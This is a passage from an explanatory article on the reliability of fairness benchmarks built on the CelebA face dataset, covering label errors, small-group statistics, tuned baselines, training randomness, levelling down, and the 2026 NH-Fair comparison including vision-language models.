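The audit did not include "attractive", "smiling" or "blond hair", the usual targets in fairness tests, because the annotators had not agreed on them often enough. According to a broader estimate in *A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset* (2022), at least a third of the images have one or more wrong labels. The paper attributes classifiers' poor performance on many attributes to poor labels, not to the difficulty of predicting them. Each image has 40 labels, so if 1% of all labels were wrong, at random,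 33% of the images would have at least one error.

*Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) reports a careful check of 100 random CelebA images, 15 of which were judged mislabelled. That rate implies about 30,000 mislabelled images in the whole dataset, but because the sample is small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 47,000. For measuring fairness, the total matters less than whether one group's images are mislabelled more often than another's.

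### Does a label mean the same for men and women?

Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2020), in *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, proposed training classifiers on extra, computer-generated faces in which the target attribute is unrelated to gender. Before testing this, they looked through examples of 26 CelebA attributes, each present in 1% to 99% of the images of each gender, and sorted the attributes into three categories.

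| Category | Criterion | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistently labelled | The researchers often disagreed with the labels and could not tell positive from negative examples | Straight hair, wavy hair, big lips, big nose, oval face, pale skin |
| Gender-dependent | Whether an image has the label depends on the person's perceived gender | Young, attractive, arched eyebrows, bushy eyebrows, pointy nose, receding hairline |
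| Gender-independent | The labels look reasonably consistent and do not seem to depend on gender | Bangs, black hair, blond hair, brown hair, gray hair, chubby, earrings, bags under eyes, eyeglasses, high cheekbones, mouth slightly open, narrow eyes, smiling, wearing hat |

The paper's example of a gender-dependent label is "young". It shows three men whom CelebA labels young beside two women whom it labels not young, and the men look older. An attribute is gender-independent if annotators seem to have used the same standard for everyone, even if the attribute is much more common in one gender, as earrings are.

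Equalized odds compares error rates among people with the same label, so when the labels are biased, a classifier can score well by learning that bias. Suppose annotators called men young up to about 50 but women only up to about 35. A classifier that applied one age limit to everyone would make many apparent errors, of opposite kinds for men and women, and fail the test. One that copied the annotators' separate limits would match every label and pass.

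The sorting relies on three researchers' impressions, and it does not always match the measurements. Ramaswamy and colleagues count "high cheekbones" among the consistent attributes, but it is the one on which Wu's annotators disagreed most often. Combining the two sources gives a rough idea of how suitable each target is:

| Attribute | Disagreements between two annotators, per 1,000 images | Contradictions in 5,068 duplicate pairs | Category |
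|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 377 | 482 | Gender-dependent |
| Wavy hair | 299 | 441 | Inconsistently labelled |
| Heavy makeup | 181 | 249 | Not sorted |
| Young | 169 | 190 | Gender-dependent |
| Smiling | 141 | 196 | Gender-independent |
| Blond hair | 101 | 112 | Gender-independent |
| Eyeglasses | 3 | 10 | Gender-independent |

"Attractive", a standard target in tests of parity and equalized odds, does worst in both counts and has a gender-dependent label as well.

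### How wrong labels create a false gap

Wrong labels can make a classifier look unfair when it is equally accurate for everyone. Suppose that it truly errs on a share e of a group's pictures, and that a share n of the group's labels is wrong, independently of the classifier's errors. With a yes-or-no label, the test counts an error in two situations: when the classifier is wrong and the label is right, which has probability e(1 − n), and when the classifier is right and the label is wrong, which has probability (1 − e)n. If both are wrong, they agree, and the test counts a correct answer. The measured error is therefore:

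$$m = e(1-n) + (1-e)n = e + n - 2en$$

Now take a classifier with a true error of 5% for both men and women, and suppose that 2% of the men's labels and 10% of the women's are wrong. Its measured error is 5 + 2 − 0.2 = 6.8% for men and 5 + 10 − 1 = 14% for women. The test shows a gap of 7.2 points where there is none. In general, with the same true error in both groups, the false gap is:

$$m_w - m_m = (n_w - n_m)(1-2e)$$

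More test images would not help, because they would only measure the false gap more precisely. Label errors can also hide a real gap. A group with a true error rate of 10% and 2% wrong labels has a measured error rate of 11.6%, and so does a group with a true error rate of 5% and 7.3% wrong labels.

If researchers know how many labels are wrong in each group, they can solve the formula for the true error:

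$$e = \frac{m-n}{1-2n}$$

For the women in the example, this gives (14 − 10)/0.8 = 5%. Estimating a noise rate of 10% to within two points means checking about 860 pictures in each group, which is a few days' work.

There is evidence that CelebA's label errors are unevenly distributed. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) compared the original labels for "mouth slightly open" with corrected ones and found that the errors were correlated with the labels "smiling", "blurry" and "high cheekbones". A test comparing smiling with unsmiling people would therefore mix the classifier's errors with the annotators'. Nobody has published a similar comparison by gender for "attractive", and most such labels have no correct version to compare with.

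The formula also assumes that the classifier's errors are independent of the errors in the labels. This assumption often fails because the classifier learned from labels with the same faults. If the errors were independent and fewer than half of the labels were wrong, the measured error would be at least as high as the share of wrong labels. But correction changed at least 15% of the labels for "mouth slightly open", while classifiers trained and tested on the original labels had a measured error of only 6%. They had learned to repeat the annotators' mistakes, and these counted as correct in the test.

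### Mislabelled blond hair

Some of CelebA's "blond hair" labels are wrong, although the attribute looks like a safer target than "attractive" because hair colour is visible and the annotators seem to have judged it the same way for men and women. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, found wrong labels while investigating why their own method did not reach 100% on this task. They subsampled the training set to about 5,000 images so that gender gave no clue to hair colour, but the resulting classifier still reached only 89% accuracy in its worst group. Many of the pictures it got wrong showed blond people, including a man, whom CelebA labels as not blond. At least one showed a woman who is not blond but is labelled blond.

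Searching through a classifier's mistakes for label errors does not show how common those errors are, because it will turn up more of them than a random sample would. Duplicate images in CelebA give a better idea. Of the 1,606 duplicates labelled blond, 112 (7%) have a copy labelled not blond.

Even a very low error rate can do a lot of damage to the group of blond men, because it is so small. If a share π of a population is truly blond and annotators mislabel a share n of all images, the share of wrong labels among the people labelled blond is:

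$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,n}{(1-\pi)\,n + \pi(1-n)}$$

Labelling errors can create a false accuracy gap between men and women even when the error rate is the same for both. Suppose 1% of the non-blond people of each gender are wrongly labelled blond. If 24% of the women are blond, about 3% of the women labelled blond have some other hair colour. If 2% of the men are blond, about 33% of the men labelled blond do. Measured against these labels, a perfect classifier would score 97% on blond women and 67% on blond men, a gap of 30 points.

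The real error rate must be lower than that, or classifiers must have learned to repeat some of the errors, because group DRO reached 88.9% accuracy on blond men. But very few wrong labels could account for the remaining 11%. If annotators had labelled one dark-haired man in 400 as blond, about 20 of the 180 "blond men" in the test set would not be blond. The best methods may therefore already be close to the highest score the labels allow, but nobody can tell without checking those 180 pictures.

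Errors in the "Male" label would have the opposite effect, making accuracy on blond men look better than it is, because classifiers are more accurate on blond women. At the audited error rate of 4.2%, about 320 of the 7,715 test images labelled male would show women. If a fifth of these women were blond, like women in the test set generally, the blond ones would make up over a third of the "blond men". The true share may be much smaller, since annotators are probably less likely to mistake a woman for a man if she has long blond hair.

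Blond men and blond women in CelebA also differ in ways that aren't labeled. *Attention IoU* (2025) mentions that earlier researchers found hidden biases in the dataset involving hair length and the amount of visible hair. A classifier may be less accurate on blond men partly because their pictures show less hair.

### What 180 pictures can show

Even with perfect labels, the test set has only 180 blond men, and another 180 would give a somewhat different result. For an accuracy p measured on n independent pictures, the standard error, which is the typical size of this chance variation, is:

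$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a measured accuracy of 87% with n = 180, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 4.9 points, in each direction, so the result is compatible with a true accuracy between about 82% and 92%.

Published differences between methods are often smaller than this. In the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, subsampling reached 85.6% on the worst group and group DRO 86.9%. Each blond man in the test set changes the score by 0.56 points, so the 1.3-point difference amounts to two or three pictures. Researchers would need more than 5,000 blond men for each method to measure a difference that small reliably on separate samples, and CelebA has 1,749 in total. The interval also excludes variation between training runs of the same method.

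The comparison becomes more precise if researchers use the fact that both classifiers see the same 180 pictures. Pictures that both get right, or both get wrong, have no effect on the difference. If the new method alone is right on b pictures and the old one alone on c, the difference and its standard error are:

$$d = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE}(d) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

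If the classifiers disagree on ten pictures and the new one is right on six of them, it is ahead by 1.1 points, with a 95% interval of ±3.4 points. If each classifier were tested on a separate set of 180 pictures, the interval would be ±6.9 points. Comparing the classifiers on the same pictures halves the uncertainty here, but it requires each classifier's answer for each picture, which a table of accuracies does not contain.

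Even a paired comparison cannot show that a difference of two or three pictures is more than chance. If the two methods are equally good, each picture on which they disagree is like a coin toss. The probability of six tosses all landing the same way is 3.1%, so the new method would have to win six pictures and lose none to meet the usual 5% standard. On 180 blond men, six pictures are 3.3 percentage points, and no smaller lead can pass this test.

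These calculations treat the pictures as independent, but the test set shows only about a thousand people, with some 20 pictures each. A classifier that gets one picture of a man wrong will probably get others of him wrong too, so ten pictures of one man are worth less than one picture each of ten men. If each person appears m times and the results for his pictures have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of pictures is:

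$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If the 180 pictures showed 60 men three times each, and results for the same man had a correlation of 0.5, the pictures would give only as much information as 90 independent ones. The interval around 87% would then widen from ±4.9 to ±6.9 percentage points. Researchers can account for this when they estimate the uncertainty by resampling people, with all their pictures, instead of single pictures.

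They would have to rely on CelebA's record of who is in each picture, which also has errors. *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021) reports that CelebA lists Jennifer Lopez and Jennifer Driver under one identity. It also reports that CelebA and a similar dataset split some people, almost always those with non-Western names, into several identities because their names are spelled in different ways. If one of a person's identities is in the training set and another is in the test set, the classifier is tested on someone it was trained on.

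The uncertainty is smaller for more balanced targets, such as "attractive". The test set should contain about 2,100 men with that label, if their share is the same as in the training set, and accuracy measured on them is uncertain by only about two points. Of the two most common CelebA tests, "attractive" therefore has large groups but poor labels, while "blond hair" has better labels but one very small group.

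Ramaswamy and colleagues are among the researchers who report intervals. For the gender-independent attributes, their method reduced the average gap between men's and women's false negative rates from 16.7 ± 5.0 points to 13.9 ± 5.2. Both classifiers were tested on the same images, so the wide overlap between these intervals does not by itself show that the improvement was due to chance. A paired interval for the difference would be needed to determine whether it was.

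### The "heavy makeup" test

One popular CelebA test had poor labels and a tiny group. Earlier researchers used "heavy makeup" as the target and gender as the sensitive attribute, because nearly everyone with the label is a woman. Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer had planned to test their method of resampling the training data on the same task, but dropped the task for reasons they explain in an appendix to *Bias Mimicking* (2022).

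Researchers assembled 200 pairs of images, each with one face that CelebA labels as wearing heavy makeup and one that it does not, and balanced the pairs across the possible combinations of men and women. Three annotators then chose which face in each pair wore heavy makeup. On average, they disagreed with CelebA 32.3% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The researchers suggest that whether a face counts as wearing heavy makeup depends on culture, lighting and camera angle.

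Qraitem and colleagues then looked at the test images from the earlier benchmark. Only nine showed men labelled as wearing heavy makeup. The researchers could not tell whether the label was right for four of these images, and three of the other five showed the same person from different angles. They concluded that results from this test would not be reliable.

With nine images, one changed answer moves the group's accuracy by 11 points and the balanced accuracy over the four groups by 2.8 points. Even a classifier that got all nine right could have a true accuracy as low as 66%, assuming the images show nine different people and are labeled correctly.

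Qraitem and colleagues instead used "smiling" and "black hair" as additional targets because they expected those labels to be more consistent. Neither attribute differs enough in frequency between men and women to cause much bias, so they had to discard training images to increase the imbalance. An attribute that is naturally very imbalanced gives researchers a strong bias to remove, but few examples of the rare combination of attribute and gender on which to test the result.

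### Can the labels be corrected?

Defenders of CelebA can argue that its labels are fixable, and Wu and colleagues have shown how to fix them for one attribute, "mouth slightly open". They wrote a detailed definition, which counts a mouth as open if there is a straw or cigarette between the lips, and labelled part of the dataset by hand. They then trained several classifiers on random portions of the hand-labelled images. Where the classifiers agreed about the remaining images, the researchers checked a sample and accepted the answers if few enough were wrong. Where the classifiers disagreed, people labelled the images or left them for another round. The researchers aimed for an error rate below 5%.

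This took 60,858 decisions by hand for a single attribute, covering 30% of the images. At the same rate, all 40 attributes would take about 2.4 million decisions. The researchers also removed 166 images as unusable and labeled 797 "information not visible", a new value for cases such as a microphone in front of the mouth.

Four networks trained on the original labels scored about 94% on the original test labels but only 85% to 86% on the corrected ones. When trained and tested on the corrected labels, they scored over 95%. Heat maps showing which parts of the picture affected one network's answer centred on the mouth after the correction, but had no clear focus there before. Adriaensen and colleagues repeated the comparison with another network and found that training on the corrected labels improved its F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, by 10.18%.

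Correcting only the test labels makes the scores more accurate, and accurate scores matter more in a fairness test than high ones. Wu and colleagues call this approach counterproductive because scores then fall by eight or nine points. It also takes much less work than correcting the training labels too, since the test set has only 19,962 pictures to check per attribute. To measure accuracy on blond men, it would be enough to check the 7,715 test images labelled male, plus any men wrongly labelled as women.

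Several shortcuts reduce the work further:

- Software can rank images by how suspicious their labels look. Speth and Hand, in *Automated Label Noise Identification for Facial Attribute Recognition*, developed an early method of this kind for CelebA. With the later ranking from *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data*, 67 of the top 100 images turned out to be mislabelled, compared with 15 of 100 random ones.
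- Some attributes should not change between pictures of the same person. Liu and Guo (2018), in *Attributes in Multiple Facial Images*, combine a classifier's answers across each person's pictures and use the result to correct labels such as "male".
- Researchers can estimate the error rates from a small corrected sample and build them into the training. Adriaensen and colleagues did this for "mouth slightly open" and gained part of the improvement that came from full correction. Allowing for three related attributes at once worked much better than allowing for only one.

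All of these methods leave some errors. A ranking based on a classifier's predictions, for example, may miss the systematic errors that the classifier has learned to repeat.

Better test labels can change which method scores best. Adriaensen and colleagues had real exam results for 856 students, as well as guesses from annotators who had been primed against male students. Their fairness method had a higher F1 score than competing methods when judged by the real results, but seemed to do worse when judged by the biased guesses. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* reports a similar effect for ImageNet, a large collection of pictures of objects. With corrected labels, the small network ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of originally mislabelled test images rose by just 6%.

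Smaller test sets with human checks have begun to appear. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) describes one made by using software to edit CelebA faces to change only the perceived sex. Five annotators then rejected failed edits and labelled the remaining images for sex, blond hair, gray hair and smiling.

None of this work covers the "attractive" label, which can't be corrected in the ordinary sense. Researchers can decide whether a straw between the lips counts as an open mouth and apply that rule to every picture, but no such rule could settle whether a face is attractive. Adding more annotators would only give a more stable average of opinions.

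## Do the reported improvements hold up?

Many reported improvements on CelebA shrink or vanish when researchers tune the standard classifier as carefully as the new method. On the blond-hair test, methods that use gender labels still beat standard training by several points. In comparisons of all men with all women, few methods help either group, and some narrow the gap between them only by doing worse on both.

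### Standard training catches up

In Sagawa and colleagues' 2019 test on classifying blond hair, worst-group accuracy was 41 percentage points higher with group DRO than with standard training. Two years later, Idrissi and colleagues gave seven training methods the same amount of tuning. For each method, they tried 50 random combinations of hyperparameters, the settings engineers choose before training, such as how much each update changes the network. They trained every combination five times and picked the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

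| Training | Uses gender labels in training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 79.7 ± 3.7% |
| *Just Train Twice* | No | 75.6 ± 7.7% |
| Subsampling, hair colours equal | No | 79.9 ± 3.3% |
| Drawing hair colours equally often | No | 82.9 ± 2.2% |
| Drawing the four groups equally often | Yes | 84.3 ± 1.8% |
| Subsampling, four groups equal | Yes | 85.6 ± 2.3% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9 ± 1.1% |

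The number after each ± is the standard deviation over the five runs. Group DRO's lead fell from 41 points to 7.2, almost entirely because standard training had improved. The remaining lead is probably not due to chance, since it is about four times its standard error, which is √((3.7² + 1.1²)/5), or 1.7 points, with five runs of each method. It amounts to 13 of the 180 pictures of blond men in the test set.

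On CelebA, the three methods that use gender labels in training did not differ significantly from one another, and neither did the other four. *Just Train Twice* scored lowest, well below the 81.1% its inventors had reported, but its results varied so much from run to run that its rank means little.

Subsampling the four groups uses under 4% of the training pictures and does about as well as group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either the task is too easy or the other methods make poor use of the extra data. They also ask whether such benchmarks represent a real problem.

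Weak baselines have nevertheless stayed in use. *NeuronTune* (2025) lists standard training on CelebA with a worst-group accuracy of 47.2% and an average accuracy of 95.6%, the same figures *Just Train Twice* reported four years earlier. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) starts from a standard classifier at 43.4% and raises it to 53.8% without gender labels or retraining. The improved classifier is still 26 points below Idrissi's standard one. This comparison is a little harsh because Idrissi and colleagues used gender labels to choose their model, but the ten-point gain alone would mislead readers about what standard training can do.

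Some comparisons avoid the work of tuning each method by copying its hyperparameters from the paper that introduced it. *VB-Mitigator* (2025), a software framework for comparing methods, mostly does this for its blond-hair test. Settings that suited one network and one version of the data may not suit another, so such a comparison partly measures how well each method's old settings transfer.

### Why labels on the validation set matter most

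Idrissi and colleagues also chose models by average validation accuracy, which requires no gender labels. Averaged over CelebA, Waterbirds and two text datasets, worst-group accuracy then fell by 15.6 points for standard training, 14.9 for group DRO and 10.4 for subsampling the groups. Using group labels in training helped less, since with labelled validation data, the best method that trained on group labels beat standard training by 7.0 points.

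Only 182 validation images show blond men, so these images have almost no influence on average accuracy. Suppose one candidate model classifies 50 more of them correctly than another but makes 60 more mistakes on the other images. Its accuracy on blond men is 27 percentage points higher, but its average accuracy is slightly lower, so someone choosing by the average would reject it.

For group DRO and methods that draw small groups more often, worst-group accuracy peaks early in training and then declines. A team has to measure accuracy on blond men to know when to stop. Labelling the validation set for gender takes about an eighth of the work of labelling the training set, so it is a sensible first step for a team with a limited budget.

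### Two identical runs can disagree

Training involves chance because the network starts from random numbers and the software shuffles the pictures before each pass through the training set. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) separated these two effects in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*. They trained a small network to recognise "smiling" from features that a larger, fixed network had computed from CelebA's pictures. In 50 runs they varied only the starting numbers, and in another 50 only the order of the pictures. After each pass they measured the average gap in true and false positive rates between men and women.

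When two training runs used the same image order, their fairness gaps rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.92, even though the networks had different initial weights. The correlation was only 0.01 between runs that had the same initial weights but used different image orders. Image order therefore accounts for nearly all of the variation in the gaps, and the images seen most recently in training have the most effect.

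This instability affects small groups most. When models were trained on US census data to predict whether a person had a high income, women with high incomes were the smallest group. The share whose prediction changed at some point late in training was nearly twice that in any other group. Overall performance stayed fairly stable, so a researcher tracking only that would miss these changes.

A researcher can therefore get a flattering result without fabricating anything, by saving the network after each training pass and reporting the version with the smallest gap. Ganesh and colleagues could even produce such a result deliberately. On the census data, one extra pass in a chosen order narrowed the gap about as much as established mitigation methods did, and a different order widened it. They also found that the gaps after successive passes of one long run had nearly the same distribution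 as the final gaps of 200 separate runs, so researchers who lack the computing power for many runs can at least report the spread within one.

Other studies found similar instability. On UTKFace, *An Empirical Investigation into Benchmarking Model Multiplicity for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports that changing the random seed, the number that fixes these chance choices, affected accuracy on faces labelled Asian more than changing the hyperparameters did. In speech recognition, *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compared six runs that differed only in their seed. For Black speakers, the range of results was 2.7 times as wide as the interval calculated from a single run by resampling the test data.

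For blond men, the two kinds of uncertainty are about equally large. The standard deviation between Idrissi's standard runs was 3.7 points, and the standard error from having only 180 test pictures is 3.0 points at that accuracy. Together they make a single run uncertain by nearly five points, and the true uncertainty is larger because some men appear in more than one picture.

### A smaller gap from a worse classifier

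Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, argue that many fairness methods cannot work as intended on image classifiers, and that their scores improve for a different reason. The argument begins with a standard way of dividing up a classifier's errors. Imagine training the same kind of network many times, each time on a different sample of pictures. For any new picture, there is an answer that most of these networks give, called the main prediction. Noise, N, is the error that even the best possible classifier would make because labels for the same picture disagree. Bias, B, is the error that arises when the main prediction differs from the best possible answer. Variance, V, is the error that arises when a single network departs from the main prediction. (This statistical "bias" has nothing to do with prejudice.)

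With suitable weights folded into N and V, the error in group G is the sum of the three, and the gap between groups 1 and 2 is:

$$E_{\text{fair}} = \big|(N_1 + B_1 + V_1) - (N_2 + B_2 + V_2)\big|$$

Simple models trained on tabular data have little variance. Most of their error comes from noise and bias and already shows up on the training data. Developers can therefore balance the errors between groups on that data and expect the balance to carry over to new cases.

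A deep image network can fit its training pictures almost perfectly, even if someone has assigned the labels at random, so its bias is close to zero. Zietlow and colleagues also set the noise to zero, which leaves:

$$E_{\text{fair}} \approx |V_1 - V_2|$$

Variance appears only on new pictures, so a fairness rule that compares errors on the training pictures has nothing to correct.

Yet such methods do improve equalized odds on test pictures. Zietlow and colleagues' explanation is that a classifier that answers at random satisfies equalized odds, just as one that gives everyone the same answer does, so a method can improve the score by damaging the classifier. Suppose that someone replaces a share q of a classifier's answers with coin tosses. A group in which it used to say yes at rate r now gets a yes at the rate:

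$$r' = (1-q)\,r + \tfrac{q}{2}$$

The second term is the same for both groups, so every gap is multiplied by 1 − q. For example, the IBM group's baseline for "attractive" recognised 88% of the women with that label and 58% of the men. If coin tosses replace half its answers, it recognises 69% and 54% respectively. The gap in false positive rates also halves, from 31 points to 15.5. By equalized odds, the classifier is twice as fair, but its accuracy falls from 78% to 64% for women and from 83% to 66.5% for men.

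Zietlow and colleagues tested oversampling, adversarial training, domain-independent training, fairness penalties and several ways of adding artificial images, each against its own baseline. On average across 13 of the CelebA attributes that Ramaswamy and colleagues had classed as gender-independent, every existing method lowered accuracy for the gender on which the classifier was less accurate. Zietlow and colleagues also varied the strength of the fairness penalties, and accuracy for that gender fell as the gap in true positive rates narrowed.

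These results are compatible with those of Idrissi and colleagues, in which several methods clearly helped the worst group, partly because the two studies compared different groups. Idrissi and colleagues compared four groups, of which the worst was blond men, while Zietlow and colleagues compared all men with all women. Blond men are 180 of the 7,715 men in the test set, so even a 41-point improvement on them raises accuracy on men by only about one point, and a few more errors on dark-haired men can cancel that. The networks also differed. Group DRO worked on CelebA only after Sagawa and colleagues had stopped the network from memorising its training pictures. Without memorisation, the bias is no longer zero and the argument does not fully apply.

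### How much did their own method help?

If variance causes the gap, more varied training pictures should reduce it. Zietlow and colleagues used an image generator to create new faces that lay between a training picture and a few similar ones with the same target label. After each training step, they measured each group's accuracy on held-out pictures and generated more faces for the group with the lowest accuracy.

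With 10,000 real training pictures, accuracy for the worse-off gender rose from 85.68% to 85.93%, averaged over 32 attributes. On CelebA's test set, that gain means about 20 more pictures of men or 30 more of women classified correctly per attribute. The gap in true positive rates between men and women widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points, so a paper that reported only this gap would have shown a worse result.

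The gain was larger with the full training set and four groups of pictures, divided by gender and target. Worst-group accuracy rose from 61.74% to 68.06%, and the gap in true positive rates fell from 22.0 to 12.3 points. Overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points, so the familiar trade-off between average and worst-group accuracy still exists with four groups.

In one of the paper's own comparisons, a simpler technique improved accuracy for the worse-off gender more than the generated faces did. RandAugment, a ready-made tool that randomly rotates, shifts or otherwise alters the training pictures without taking account of gender, raised that accuracy from 89.15% to 90.17%. The generated faces alone raised it to 89.63%. Using both raised it to 90.33%, so RandAugment alone achieved most of the combined gain.

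### Is there really no label noise?

Zietlow and colleagues set noise to zero because CelebA records one label per picture, so no picture has conflicting labels. They acknowledge that people often label images inconsistently. Recording a single label hides this disagreement, but it shows up in Wu and colleagues' duplicate pictures.

If annotators departed from the usual label with probability n, independently for each copy of an image, the labels on two copies would differ with probability 2n(1 − n). The "attractive" labels differ on 9.5% of the pairs, which gives n = 5%. The original CelebA network disagreed with 19% of all "attractive" labels, so about a quarter of its apparent errors could be noise. For blond hair, n is 1.1%, which is also about a quarter of a typical classifier's 4.4% error. The true noise is higher if the same annotator often labelled both copies.

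Part of the argument survives. A network can memorise wrong labels as well as right ones, so a rule that compares errors on the training pictures still finds nothing to correct. But the gap on new pictures becomes:

$$E_{\text{fair}} \approx \big|(N_1 + V_1) - (N_2 + V_2)\big|$$

More varied training pictures reduce only the variance. If annotators labelled one gender less consistently than the other, part of the gap between genders would remain until the labels improved, no matter how many pictures the researchers added. Nobody knows how large that part is for the "attractive" label.

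### When is levelling down wrong?

Levelling down means narrowing a gap by making results worse for the better-off group, or for every group. Suppose a program for examining photographs of moles misses 10% of cancers in light-skinned patients and 20% in dark-skinned patients. If its developers make it miss 20% in both groups, the gap closes, but more cancers go undetected and no dark-skinned patient is better off. Zietlow and colleagues found a more extreme case, in which both groups lost accuracy.

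Critics in law and ethics say that a measure which rewards levelling down no longer reflects why equality matters. Besides material harm, levelling down can stigmatise people, weaken solidarity between groups and show unequal concern for them. It also misses a chance to improve the position of the group that was already worse off.

Some philosophers defend levelling down in certain cases. *Total lockdown and fairness towards the sufferer*, an article on health policy, argues that levelling down can express a commitment to people's equal moral worth, and that this commitment sometimes outweighs an improvement in well-being. A related defence is that fairness depends on how an institution treats people as well as on how they fare. On this view, an agency that knowingly uses a test that works better for one group wrongs the other, even if withdrawing the test would help nobody. Other egalitarians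 deny that their principle requires levelling down, because they understand equality as a common good and prefer an equal state in which everyone does better.

Rules other than equal error rates may have the same problem. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) considers rules that compare groups by how many of their members reach a minimum standard, or by how well their worst-off members do. A developer could satisfy either kind of rule by lowering the figure in every group.

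The defences are strongest where people depend on an institution and can reasonably demand equal treatment from it. They give little support to levelling down on CelebA, because a program's errors about someone's hair don't affect whether anyone is respected or receives a benefit. In a research test, nothing makes up for the lost accuracy. Zietlow and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the accuracy of the worst-off group, which a method can raise only by making fewer errors on that group.

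### A larger comparison in 2026

In February 2026, Tan and colleagues published NH-Fair, a benchmark that tests whether methods can improve fairness without harming any group. It covers CelebA, UTKFace, FairFace, Waterbirds, Facet (photographs of people), and HAM10000 and Fitzpatrick17k (pictures of skin conditions). The researchers allowed each method 100 to 200 hyperparameter trials on each dataset and averaged the final results over five runs. This took more than 10,000 hours of computing time on A100 processors.

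On CelebA, the target was "wavy hair". Some of the results were:

| Training | Accuracy, worse-off gender | Accuracy, better-off gender | Equalized-odds score | Demographic parity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.76% | 90.52% | 81.91 | 67.20 |
| RandAugment | 83.89% | 90.69% | 81.73 | 67.37 |
| DFR | 83.78% | 90.52% | 81.83 | 67.30 |
| Group DRO | 83.50% | 89.81% | 78.73 | 66.41 |
| GapReg | 83.17% | 89.07% | 93.94 | 75.91 |
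| MCDP | 77.13% | 84.65% | 89.63 | 93.11 |

Each fairness score is 100 minus the gap in percentage points, so higher is better. GapReg, which adds to the loss a penalty for the gap, raised the equalized-odds score from 81.91 to 93.94, cutting the average gap from 18.1 points to 6.1. It also lowered accuracy by 0.6 points for the worse-off gender and 1.5 points for the better-off one. MCDP, which uses a different penalty, came close to demographic parity but lowered accuracy by about six points for each gender. A paper that listed only the fairness scores could present both methods as large successes.

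No method detectably improved results for the worse-off gender. The best result, from RandAugment, was 0.13 points above standard training, whose runs had a standard deviation of 0.23. The choice of optimizer, the procedure that updates the network, made a bigger difference. Standard training reached 83.76% with one common optimizer and 82.85% with another. A researcher who used the better optimizer for a new method and the worse one for the baseline could report a gain of nearly a point even if the method had no effect.

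Using "wavy hair" weakens the CelebA part of this comparison. Duplicate labels for this attribute contradict each other often enough to imply noise of about 4.6%, a third of the standard classifier's error, and no training method can remove that noise. The researchers also divided CelebA's images at random, so many celebrities probably appear in both the training and the test set. Both problems affect every method, but they could hide real differences between the methods.

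The results on the other datasets were not much better. Apart from RandAugment, NH-Fair tested 12 methods in 83 combinations of method and dataset. On the test sets, both groups did better than under standard training in 22 of these combinations, and both did worse in 39. Group DRO improved results for both groups on one of seven datasets, and GapReg did so on none. DFR, which retrains only the last layer on data balanced by group, improved results for both groups on all seven validation sets, which are used to choose a model, but on only two test sets.

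### Data augmentation

RandAugment was the only method that Tan and colleagues counted as better for both groups on all seven datasets. They left out its colour changes, which could have altered skin tone. They recommend trying it before any specialised fairness method because it needs no group labels and takes little compute.

With augmentation, the worse-off group gained 1.4 points on FairFace and 1.8 on Fitzpatrick17k, but almost nothing on CelebA and HAM10000. The accuracy gap between the groups widened slightly on five of the seven datasets because the better-off group gained more. The paper's abstract claims consistent gains in parity, which overstates the result if parity means equal accuracy. Both groups did at least as well as before, and the gap between them stayed roughly the same.

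### Birds are easier than people

Several methods that failed on CelebA worked well on Waterbirds. The table gives the change in accuracy for the worse-off group, compared with standard training.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| OxonFair (adjusts the outputs after training) | −0.13 | +5.32 |
| DFR | +0.02 | +4.89 |
| FSCL (pulls together the features of images with the same label) | −1.20 | +2.08 |
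| Mixup (blends pairs of training pictures) | −1.02 | +1.79 |
| Bias Mimicking (resamples the training data) | −0.90 | +1.76 |

Ten of the 13 methods improved results for the worse-off group on Waterbirds, and two did so on CelebA. Tan and colleagues conclude that a link between birds and backgrounds may be easier to correct for than differences between groups of people, and that success on Waterbirds can make a fairness method look better than it is. Facet was an exception among the datasets of people. An adversarial method for detecting whether a face was visible raised accuracy for the worse-off gender from 64.25% to 68.60%.

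Part of the contrast comes from how the tests are built. In the Waterbirds test set, birds appear equally often on land and on water, so a classifier that stops relying on the background makes fewer errors. When CelebA is divided at random, the share of men with wavy hair is about the same in the test set as in training, and so is the share of women. The link between gender and hair or styling therefore still helps a classifier predict the test labels, and a method that removes this clue lowers accuracy.

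Even on Waterbirds, how much mitigation methods appear to help depends on the baseline. Tan and colleagues ran their main comparison with ResNet-18, a fairly small network. When they switched to ResNet-50 with standard training, accuracy for the worse-off group rose from 84.20% to 88.51%, nearly as much as the best mitigation methods had achieved. A larger network did not produce a similar gain on CelebA.

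### Vision-language models

Tan and colleagues also tested general models not trained on these tasks. CLIP, from 2021, chose between two captions, one for wavy hair and one for hair that is not wavy. Models released in 2024 and 2025 answered a yes-or-no question about each picture. Developers have since released stronger models, so these results describe that generation.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy, worse-off gender | Accuracy gap | Equalized-odds score |
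|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training on CelebA | 86.57% | 83.76% | 6.76 | 81.91 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 83.71% | 80.54% | 7.62 | 84.81 |
| CLIP | 74.07% | 67.43% | 15.97 | 83.72 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 74.04% | 72.18% | 4.47 | 92.76 |
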